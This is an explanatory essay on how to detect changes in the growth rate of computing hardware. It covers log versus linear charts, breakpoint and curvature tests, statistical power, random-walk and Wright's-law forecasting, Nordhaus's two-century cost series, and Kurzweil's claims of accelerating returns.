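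Ten percent is far worse than guessing, so most of these people probably weren't answering at random. They seem to have assumed that deaths rose most where the line was steepest, but on a log axis the steepest part shows the fastest percentage growth. The experiment shows that people misread amounts on a log axis, but it didn't test whether they can see a change in the growth rate, which is the main reason to use a log axis for hardware. In the comments below their summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), Romano and colleagues accept that log graphs might work better for other questions.

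They also asked for a forecast of deaths one week ahead. The average answer was 63,429 with the linear axis and 71,250 with the log axis, and the actual number was 54,256. Deaths rose by only about 40% that week, and growth over such a short period looks nearly straight on a linear axis.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the opposite with a harder task. Its 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and forecast the number of cases on day 30, by which time the fastest had grown at least tenfold. Their forecasts for the two slowest epidemics were clearly better with log graphs than with linear ones. For the faster epidemics, log graphs helped mainly when the linear graph's axis ran to ten times the height the data needed, which squashed the curve against the bottom.

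This makes sense because a log axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, and people seem to be good at extending straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. But the study by Hutzler and colleagues may overstate the benefit of log graphs, because its volunteers had just been briefed on log scales and because growth in every epidemic was slowing, which made people's usual underestimates less wrong.

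Training seems to help, but only partly. Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that log graphs led to less accurate forecasts, and that education reduced the effect without eliminating it. In *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, humanities and formal science students did equally well before a short lesson, but those with a stronger mathematical background learned more from it. Duncan Menge and colleagues warned in 2018 that log scales may also cause ecologists to misinterpret data, and Romano and colleagues cite their work as evidence that even experts struggle.

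It is less clear whether the axis changes what people want done. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,500 Canadians saw a linear graph, a log graph or no graph. Support for staying at home and expectations of when people would return to work were essentially the same in all three groups. Support had little room to rise, since 54% already gave it the maximum score, and most people had probably seen such graphs in the news.

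Ryan and Evers found that log graphs reduced support for government action. Romano and colleagues also report effects on policy views, but theirs are doubtful. A simple comparison of their two groups shows no detectable difference in support for closing businesses, preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for them. They find differences only after adjusting for other variables, including whether each person understood the graphs. The choice of axis affected that understanding, so adjusting for it can create differences that the randomised comparison does not support.

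### A hardware series on both axes

Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales show what readers can see on each axis. The quarterly addition at the start of 2023 is again set to 1.

| Start of | Capacity added per quarter | Rise on a linear axis | Rise on a log axis (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | – | – |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 15 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 2026 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0.40 |

People can see the slowdown in growth only on a log axis, where the line bends at the start of 2024 and then rises at half its earlier slope. On a linear axis, the curve keeps getting steeper every year.

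The log axis is misleading about amounts. Quarterly additions rose by 22.5 units during 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, but that rise takes up only a quarter of the line's total height. A chipmaker planning factories or a utility planning power stations needs to know the amount, and can read it more easily from a linear axis.

Log axes can also make large gaps look small. If sixfold growth had continued, quarterly additions would have reached 216 by the start of 2026, nearly six times the actual figure. On a log chart 12 centimetres tall that covers these three years, the gap would be about 4 centimetres. On a chart of the same height that covers twelve orders of magnitude, as Koomey's series does, the gap would be less than 8 millimetres. That is small enough to overlook, as the slowdown in energy efficiency was. Readers therefore need a statistical test as well as the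 chart to decide whether a long-term trend has changed.

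## How a change in the growth rate can be detected

Analysts measure a growth rate by fitting a straight line to data on a log scale. They take the base-10 logarithm of each chip's speed, price-performance or transistor count and regress it on the chip's release date:

log10(value) = a + b × date + error

Least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The slope b is the growth rate in OOMs per year, so a slope of 0.15 means that speed doubles every two years. Without the logarithms, the newest chips would dominate the fit because their speeds are thousands of times larger.

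A straight line fitted to the data gives a single growth rate even if the rate has changed. The residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the line, can reveal the change. If growth has sped up, the data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. If growth has slowed, the pattern is reversed. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, reports the speeding-up pattern in one of its two scores. The pattern is only a hint, since noise can also produce it.

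### Curvature, breakpoints and separate windows

One test adds a squared term to the line:

log10(value) = a + b × t + c × t²

The growth rate at time t is then b + 2ct, so growth is speeding up if c is positive and slowing down if c is negative. If growth slows steadily from 0.15 to 0.12 OOMs a year over ten years, c is −0.0015. By convention, analysts say the rate has changed if c is more than about two standard errors from zero. A curvature term suits gradual change, but extrapolating it is risky. In this example, the growth rate would reach zero 40 years after the ten-year period and then turn negative.

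A breakpoint model uses one slope before some date and another slope after it. It suits sudden changes, such as the drop in the growth of chip sales after 2023 that Epoch AI reports. The Chow test measures how much the break improves the fit. Let S1 be the sum of squared residuals from a single line, S2 the sum from two separate lines, and n the number of data points:

F = ((S1 − S2) / 2) / (S2 / (n − 4))

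A large F means that two lines fit the data much better than one. The usual thresholds for F apply only if the analyst chose the break date in advance. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one will often find a large F in data with no break at all. To correct for this, the analyst can simulate many series with steady growth and realistic noise, search each one in the same way, and count how often the best break has an F at least as large as the one found in the real data.

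*TasteVal* used such a search on both of its scores and found a clear break in one, at 11 December 2025. The other score's F was also largest at that date, at 7.2. If the date had been chosen in advance, an F of 7.2 would give a p-value below 0.03 even with only ten data points. The p-value adjusted for the search was 0.12, so the study kept a single trend for that score.

The simplest test is to fit a line to each of two periods and compare the slopes. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two slopes' squared standard errors. Analysts can also fit a line within a fixed-length window that slides along the series, which shows roughly when the rate changed. But short windows contain few data points, so their slopes are noisy.

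These methods can agree that a rate has changed but disagree about the current rate, so rejecting a constant rate does not show which model of the change is right. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) applied all three to global temperatures since 1970, after subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Both the curvature and breakpoint tests rejected a constant rate of warming. But the curvature model put the current rate at 0.25–0.29 °C per decade, depending on the dataset, while the breakpoint model put it at 0.34–0.42 °C. Estimates from moving ten-year windows agreed much better with the breakpoint model.

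### Intervals and penalties for extra parameters

A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimated growth rate depends on which chips are in the dataset. The analyst draws chips at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some chips appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst estimates the growth rate from this sample, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The 90% interval is the range containing the middle 90% of these estimates.

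If the model has a breakpoint, the analyst should re-estimate its date in every sample, because the date is uncertain too. *TasteVal* does this for its main interval and reports that fixing the date would have made the interval narrower.

A forecast for individual chips needs a wider range, called a prediction interval, which also includes the scatter of chips around the trend. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their bootstrap prediction intervals. This is weak evidence that growth was steady, because if the doubling time had risen from 2.0 to 2.5 years in 2014, counts in 2018 would have been only 24% below the old trend.

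Extra parameters let a model follow noise, so a better fit alone doesn't justify them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges for each one:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, meaning how probable the data are under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better. For small samples, a corrected version (AICc) adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1), where n is the number of data points. With n = 55, the total penalty is about 6 for 3 parameters and 55 for 18.

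Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, used AICc to compare three descriptions of the number of transistors per square millimetre on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013.

| Model | AICc |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth at two successive rates (doubling every 17 months, then every 33) | −26 |
| Two S-shaped curves | −40 |
| Six S-shaped curves | −46 |

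If two models' scores differ by d, the usual rule favours the lower-scoring model by a factor of e^(d/2). This gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 for two S-curves over the exponential model, and 20 to 1 for six S-curves over two. The case for six is weaker than those odds suggest, because Burg and Ausubel chose the starting values for their fits with an algorithm that searched for flat stretches. But their exponential model is clearly flawed, since its residuals are strongly correlated and every chip since 1999 lies above the fitted line.

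Burg and Ausubel also find that miniaturisation has slowed since 2000. The two findings are compatible because a chip's height above the line depends on all earlier growth, while the current growth rate depends only on the slope.

### How many years it takes to see a slowdown

Suppose the doubling time of chip performance rises from 2.0 to 2.5 years. The slope falls from 0.150 to 0.120 OOMs a year, a drop of 0.03. Suppose also that companies release 20 chips a year, that these scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOMs (a factor of two), and that their errors are independent. If releases are evenly spaced, the standard error of the slope is

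standard error = scatter × √(12 / (chips per year × years³))

The table assumes that the earlier growth rate is known exactly. The last column is the statistical power, the chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level will detect the slowdown.

| Years of data after the slowdown | Standard error (OOMs per year) | Slowdown divided by standard error | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.021 | 1.4 | 30% |
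| 6 | 0.016 | 1.9 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.010 | 2.9 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 4.1 | 98% |

After five years, an analyst would miss this slowdown 70% of the time. A typical 95% interval for the doubling time would run from 1.9 to 3.8 years, which includes both the old rate and a slowdown much worse than the real one. A finding of "no significant change" after five years is therefore poor evidence that growth has been steady.

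Collecting data for more years makes a change easier to detect than adding more chips per year does, because extra years both add data and spread the dates further apart. Doubling the number of years cuts the standard error of the estimated growth rate by a factor of 2.8, while doubling the number of chips per year cuts it by a factor of 1.4. With eight years of data after the change, the chance of detecting it is 83% if the earlier rate is known exactly, but 54% if that rate must also be estimated from eight years of data. Getting back to 83% takes about ten years of data on each side of the change.

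The same problem arises with temperatures. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) estimated in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* that warming in one dataset had been 53% faster since 2012 than from 1970 to 2012. Changes near the end of a series are the hardest to detect, and with only eleven years of data after this one, the increase would have had to exceed 100% to be statistically significant.

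Analysts can detect a change more easily if they have an independent reason to expect it at a particular date, because they don't have to correct for searching across many dates. The end of Dennard scaling, for example, is a reason to expect a change in the growth of energy efficiency. Analysts can also remove known sources of scatter, for example by comparing chips at the same number format. Foster and Rahmstorf needed such an adjustment because neither of their tests reached 95% confidence on the unadjusted temperatures. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, objects that their tests ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment. The same objection applies to hardware analysts who convert prices or speeds to a common standard.

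### How the choice of data can create or hide a change

If a chip line's performance doubles in one step every two years and stays flat in between, its average growth is 41% a year. Growth measured over a single year, however, is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that year includes a step. An analyst using one-year windows could therefore report that progress has stopped one year and sped up the next, even though the long-run rate has not changed.

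| Length of window | Growth per year it can show |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% or 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 3 years | 26% or 59% |
| 5 years | 32% or 52% |
| 10 years | 41% |

Windows that cover a whole number of release cycles give the correct growth rate, and long windows are never far off. Real release cycles are irregular, so a window that covers several generations is safest. The table also shows that someone can raise or lower the apparent growth rate by choosing the start date. Over three years, the rate is more than twice as high when the window starts just before a step as when it starts just after one.

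Correlated errors make a trend look more certain than it is if they are treated as independent. Chips that share a manufacturing process or a design tend to lie on the same side of the trend, often for years. If 20 chips a year carry only as much information as 5 independent ones, the standard error after eight years is 0.021 instead of 0.010, no better than five years of data would give if the errors were independent. Ignoring correlation can also create false breaks. When Beaulieu and colleagues treated the errors in one temperature series as independent, they found breaks around 2000 and 2012 that disappeared once they allowed for correlation.

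Using only the best chip of each year can create apparent growth even when the average chip isn't improving, because the best of many chips tends to be further above average than the best of a few. With a scatter of 0.3 OOMs, the best of 5 chips is on average 0.35 OOMs above the mean, and the best of 20 is 0.56 above it. If the number of releases rises from 5 to 20 a year over five years, the best chip improves by an extra 0.04 OOMs a year, which is more than enough to hide the slowdown in the worked example. Burg and Ausubel had good reason to use only the densest chip each year, since they wanted to know what factories could make and had no data on lesser chips from the early years. Such a series describes the frontier and may not reflect the typical chip.

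A change in the kinds of items in a sample can also look like a change in the growth rate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) offers two readings of the same data on training compute. In the first, the doubling time lengthened from four months to five after 2017. In the second, a group of much larger models split off in late 2015, while compute for ordinary models kept growing at about the same rate. The paper favours the second reading, partly because it predicted later models better. A regression on the pooled data cannot settle the question, because the analyst has to decide which models belong together before fitting it.

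A series of S-shaped curves can look like one exponential, which makes a change in the growth rate hard to detect. The usual S-curve is the logistic, whose percentage growth rate is r × (1 − size / limit). The rate starts near r, falls to half of r when the technology is halfway to its limit, and then approaches zero. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as the sum of many such curves, each for a different innovation. In each of Burg and Ausubel's six waves, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely moved for at least three. Tenfold growth in six years is 47% a year, but the average over the full nine years is 29%. An analyst who sees only a flat stretch may conclude that the trend has ended when another wave is about to begin. It is just as easy to expect another wave and be wrong, because past waves do not guarantee a next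 one.

### Progress as a random walk

Ordinary regression assumes that each year's deviation from the trend is temporary. If chips are unusually cheap this year, next year's prices are expected to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead assume that deviations last. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

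this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average change + random shock

A lucky year lowers the path permanently, because later progress starts from the new level. The best estimate of the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The values in between cancel out, so the choice of start and end dates matters even more than in a regression.

The expected squared error of a forecast is

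K² × (τ + τ² / m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average. The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ² / m term from error in the estimated average rate. The error in the average rate matters more when the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back.

In Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data, transistor prices fell by an average of 39% a year, with K = 0.24 in natural logarithms. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) as a factor.

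| Years ahead | Using 5 yearly changes | Using 37 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 5 | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 10 | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| 20 | 11× | 3.8× |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies as if from various past dates. Each forecast used only the previous five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched the errors once they let part of each shock carry over into the next year. The factors in the table leave out this carryover, so they are somewhat too small.

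Forecasts also improved when Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. Old data would have made forecasts worse if growth rates often changed a lot, so the improvement supports a fairly steady rate as a starting assumption. However, most of the 53 technologies were chemicals, and for computers over longer periods, Farmer and Lafond cite evidence of superexponential growth, including a 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues.

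A slowdown is much harder to detect if progress follows a random walk. The standard error of the average rate is then K divided by the square root of the number of years, no matter how many chips are in the data. With the shocks seen in transistor prices, the standard error after eight years is 0.037 OOMs a year, more than the 0.03 slowdown in the worked example. Detecting that slowdown would take about 46 years, compared with six in the regression. Chip data probably fall between the two, because some scatter comes from differences between products and averages out, while a delayed factory process can set back every later chip. Confidence intervals from an ordinary regression are therefore probably too narrow.

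### Wright's law

Both of these models tie progress to time. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, ties it to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.85 for transistors, so their price fell by about 44% with every doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

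Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with five other formulas, including a generalised Moore's law in which cost falls exponentially with time. They used records of 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies. For each technology, they fitted the formulas to the data up to a past date, forecast the later costs and measured the errors, 37,745 in all.

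Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind and fell short mainly at long horizons. A formula based only on annual production did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

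Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year. On their figures, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 2.9 after twenty, so the 2.5% is not the yearly loss of accuracy.

Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall exponentially at the rate w × g, just as Moore's law predicts an exponential fall. Cumulative production is also smoother than annual production, since one bad year hardly changes the total, so it rarely departs far enough from exponential growth for the data to distinguish the two laws. When Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies, they gave Wright's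 law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law predict different price trends when production growth changes. Cumulative transistor production grew about 79% a year in the data of Lafond and colleagues. If that growth fell to 34%, which is half the rate on a log scale, the yearly fall in price would shrink from 39% to 22% under Wright's law but stay the same under Moore's law. A boom in chip sales should speed up progress under Wright's law, but only if higher production causes costs to fall. Causation may also run the other way, because people buy more chips when prices fall.

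## Long historical series and the claim of ever-faster growth

Detecting a change in a growth rate takes many years of data, and the longest record of computing costs begins with clerks who did sums by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to personal computers of 2006, and found almost no progress before the Second World War and very fast progress after it. Others, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, believe that the percentage growth rate has been rising for over a century and will continue to rise.

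### Clerks and computers on one scale

Nordhaus's unit of computing power is the speed of a person calculating by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chained several measures together. For devices up to about 1944 he used the time needed for an addition, and assumed that machines unable to multiply did so by repeated addition. A formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec connects these devices to later ones:

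computing power = (6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator is the information handled in one operation, in bits. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the person with the pencil, that average is about 16 seconds. For computers from the war to about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula by Kenneth Knight that also counts the time spent reading data in and writing results out. For newer machines, he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of programs.

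Errors can build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus compared its two ends directly. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula alone and 410 billion times by the chained index. These results are very close for a scale that covers nearly twelve orders of magnitude, although the check involved only arithmetic.

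Nordhaus calculated a price by adding the cost of owning each machine to its operating costs. For the cost of ownership, he assumed 10% interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

The early data are much less reliable. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers the data on only 12 of them reasonably sound. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk, so on a log scale a threefold error equals about half the progress made before the war.

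The operator's skill also mattered. At a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion averaged 75 seconds on the addition problems, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator averaged 120. Nordhaus rates the champion at about 4.5 times the speed of hand calculation, but people who had passed the lowest abacus licensing exam at only 1.1 times.

### Growth by decade

Nordhaus reports growth rates as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so doubling every year is a rate of 69%, not 100%. The table converts the rates for performance per inflation-adjusted dollar into ordinary yearly growth and doubling times.

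| Period | Logarithmic rate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% | 1.1 years |

The pre-war rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Nordhaus searched for the date of the break, 1944 fitted best, but the neighbouring years fitted almost as well. Only the jumps in the rate in 1945 and 1985 are clearly significant. Between those years the rate fell in steps too small to detect individually, and its decline after 1995 could be noise.

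An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), used 107 devices and put average growth at 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The later paper's average of 45% a year since 1945 is a logarithmic rate, equal to 57% a year in ordinary terms, so the two estimates are close.

The draft also lists yearly falls in cost by decade: 50% in the 1940s, 41% in the 1950s, 17% in the 1960s, 23% in the 1970s, 59% in the 1980s and 58% from 1990 to 2001. These figures match the draft's total fall since 1940, about 11 orders of magnitude, only if they are logarithmic rates. As ordinary percentages, they would give a fall of 15 orders of magnitude. Performance per dollar therefore grew 19% a year in the 1960s, 26% in the 1970s and about 80% after 1980. Nordhaus seems to have confused the two kinds of rate in the draft's statement that computing power was growing 100-fold per decade at the latest rate.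 That is right for ordinary growth of 58% a year, but a logarithmic rate of 58% gives 330-fold growth.

The timing of the slump also differs between the two versions. It covers the 1960s and 1970s in the draft but is deepest from 1975 to 1985 in the published paper. Nordhaus could not establish when the slump happened or what caused it.

### Other series and their shared data

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares Nordhaus's draft with several other estimates and gives the results in years per factor of ten. The other estimates include Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of hardware costs, done for a report on simulating brains, and Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). In the table, MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second.

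| Series | Measure, per dollar | Period | Years per factor of ten | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | standard operations | 1940–2001 | about 5 | 55% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | about 5 | 56% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | since the 1940s | 5.6 | 51% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | since the 1940s | 7.7 | 35% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 2000–2014 | 4 | 78% |
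| AI Impacts | FLOP/s at 32 bits | about 2011–2017 | 10–16 | 15–26% |

In three series, long-run growth in simple operations per dollar is a factor of ten every five to six years. The agreement among them is only limited evidence for that rate, because they share much of their data. Nordhaus's draft draws heavily on figures that Moravec compiled, and to some extent on Kurzweil's. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a dataset by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, most of which also came from Moravec.

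Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate list by John McCallum, so their results are a better check on Nordhaus's draft. They also found a slowdown, which they placed in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by faster growth. That makes the slowdown more believable. However, their results aren't an independent check on Nordhaus's published paper, which also used McCallum's list.

The growth rate also depends on the measure used. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, instructions per dollar grew 51% a year and floating-point operations per dollar 35%, a gap that compounds to a factor of three over a decade. AI Impacts also looked at a Wikipedia list of the cheapest ways to buy a billion FLOP/s, which implies a factor of ten every four years, but called it dubious. Its researchers spent half an hour trying to substantiate the list's 2015 price, which was less than a tenth of any they had found, and could not.

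### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil writes in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that the price-performance of computing doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about once a year by 2000. He gives two reasons why the rate should keep rising.

One proposed explanation for ever-faster growth is that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Now they design new ones on computers that fill in many of the details, and automated factories make the chips. The other explanation is that computing becomes more useful as it gets cheaper, so companies invest more in improving it.

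Kurzweil accepts that any single technology eventually reaches a limit. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios, and they replaced tubes. Progress in each technology follows an S-curve, and in Kurzweil's account the successive S-curves together produce accelerating growth.

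The feedback is real but doesn't establish that growth accelerates. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the industry may need better tools and more money every year just to keep the same pace. The investor Steve Jurvetson also describes a cascade of S-curves in *moores law over 125 years* (2023) and concludes that computation follows "a pure exponential".

Kurzweil's starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the other series. If computing power per dollar had doubled every three years from 1900 to 1940, computing would have become about 10,000 times cheaper. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data imply a factor of ten every 20 years before the 1940s, or 100 over the same period, and Nordhaus found almost no change in cost. If progress did start more slowly, the total acceleration was larger, but most of it happened in the few years around the war.

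The researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law "never was valid", because people kept changing what it referred to. Moore changed both the rate and the kind of chip in 1975. In the 1980s, others settled on a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 18 months. In the 1990s, they applied the same 18 months to processor power, and then to computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi argued that with so many versions, people could nearly always find data to fit one.

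Tuomi found a problem in Moore's 1975 paper too. The newest chip in the paper was a memory with 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Using 32,000 would reduce the factor he credited to cleverness from 100 to 50.

Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two of Kurzweil's own computers could never have existed. One was a quarter-MIPS machine that cost several million dollars, which he used at MIT in 1967. The other was a 1,000-MIPS machine that he had recently bought for $2,000. Kurzweil wrote that Tuomi was trying to prove that information technology is "flat (i.e., linear)".

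This defence misses the point, as Muehlhauser and Rieber explain. Tuomi claimed only that growth wasn't exponential in the strict sense of a constant percentage rate, not that it was linear. Kurzweil's two computers show that the total gain was enormous, but two points cannot show whether the rate between them was steady, rising or falling. It's also an odd defence of accelerating returns, since Kurzweil himself thinks the rate was not constant.

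### Six series that bend upward

The most careful statistical case for acceleration comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series from Koh and Magee, five of which start in the nineteenth century:

- storage per unit of volume and per dollar, from punch cards to optical disks
- transmission speed, and speed per dollar over a given distance, from single cables to optical ones
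- instructions per second, and per second per dollar, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits

Each series contains only record-breakers, meaning devices that beat everything before them. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a log scale and concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals and found that the trends were not straight and that the errors were not independent. They therefore let neighbouring errors be correlated and replaced the straight line with a formula that can bend either way:

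performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The parameter λ (lambda) sets the shape of the growth curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is subexponential if λ is positive and superexponential if it is negative. With a negative λ, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. At that point, called a finite-time singularity, the formula gives infinite performance.

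Kurzweil's doubling times of three, two and one years fit this pattern, with λ at about −0.03 and the singularity in 2050. But Kurzweil describes the growth as a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. The doubling time would then shrink by a constant ratio, from three years to two and then to 1.3.

λ was negative and statistically significant for all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a plain exponential. They then compared the bending formula with two other models of accelerating growth, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of plain exponentials joined at the best-fitting date. They scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which resembles the AIC but penalizes each extra parameter more heavily unless there are very few data points.

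The two joined exponentials scored better than the bending formula in five of the six series, despite having an extra parameter, while the double exponential scored worse than the bending formula in four. These differences were too small to establish which formula fits best. The data rule out steady growth, but they can't distinguish growth that keeps speeding up from growth that sped up once.

The evidence against steady growth is strong, though probably a little weaker than the published tests suggest, because one of them compares a single exponential with two joined ones whose break date was chosen from the same data. A series of records can also steepen because engineers build more machines, but this effect is small here. If computers vary around their average by a factor of two, going from 5 new models to 500 raises the best one by only about half an order of magnitude, while the series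 cover more than ten orders of magnitude. The weak pre-war data are a bigger concern, since the measured acceleration depends on how slow growth was then.

Nagy and colleagues doubted that the trend could be reliably projected into the future. If the bending formula is right, the trend must break before its singularity, because performance cannot become infinite. The estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. They noted that the trend could end sooner because of physical limits or the cost of a chip factory, which by one estimate was doubling every three years. They also warned that a curve that fits the past may predict badly. Two joined exponentials are no safer, because the model allows the growth rate to change once and gives no reason why it couldn't change again.

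An appendix offers a possible mechanism for the bending formula, in which an innovation requires many steps and arrives only when the slowest is finished. The possible distributions for the date of the slowest step are known, and with a suitable definition of cost they lead to subexponential, exponential or superexponential growth. Superexponential growth requires a date by which every step is certain to be finished. Since the mechanism can produce any of the three, it gives no reason to expect acceleration.

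### One jump or continuing acceleration

The two readings lead to different forecasts. If growth sped up once, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators, there is no reason to expect it to speed up again. If growth speeds up continuously, it should be faster in each later period, including during the age of electronic computers.

Nordhaus's post-war figures do not show ever-faster growth; the rate mostly rose and fell without a clear trend. A straight line fitted to the six logarithmic growth rates since 1945 rises by about 5 percentage points per decade, with a standard error of about 4. That rise could easily be chance, though six points are too few for a powerful test. A single jump followed by steady growth doesn't fit either, since performance per dollar grew 24% a year from 1975 to 1985 and 110% a year in the following decade.

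Another way to use the same figures is to imagine a forecaster who always expects growth over the next ten years to continue at the rate of the period just ended.

| Forecast made in | Gain expected over ten years | Gain at the rate that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.1× | 91× |
| 1955 | 91× | 70× |
| 1965 | 70× | 38× |
| 1975 | 38× | 9× |
| 1985 | 9× | 1,700× |
| 1995 | 1,700× | 440× |

Four of the six forecasts are too high, which counts against continuous acceleration. But those four are too high by at most a factor of about four, while the other two are too low by factors of about 90 and 190. Someone who ruled out sudden accelerations would have been badly wrong twice in sixty years.

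Later data weaken the case for superexponential growth. Nordhaus's fastest period was 1985–95, with a doubling time of 0.9 years. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, instructions per dollar doubled every 1.2 years from 2000 to 2014, and AI Impacts notes that the series appears to drop sharply in its last few years. From about 2011 to 2017, the doubling time for the cheapest 32-bit FLOP/s was between 3 and 5 years. For AI chips sold from early 2023 to late 2025, it was 1.7 years by Epoch AI's fitted trend, or about 2.1 years when calculated from the total gain over the period. These figures use different measures and cover different chips, so the differences between them may not reflect real changes in pace, but all the later doubling times are longer than Nordhaus's for 1985–95. If Kurzweil's three doubling times were extended in a straight line, the doubling time would have reached half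 a year by 2025.

Storage slowed too, although storage per dollar was one of the six series that bent upward. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, every three years for about 20 years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Annual growth fell from 59% to 41% and then to 19%. Hard drives had been getting exponentially cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat up to 2014, when Muehlhauser and Rieber were writing.

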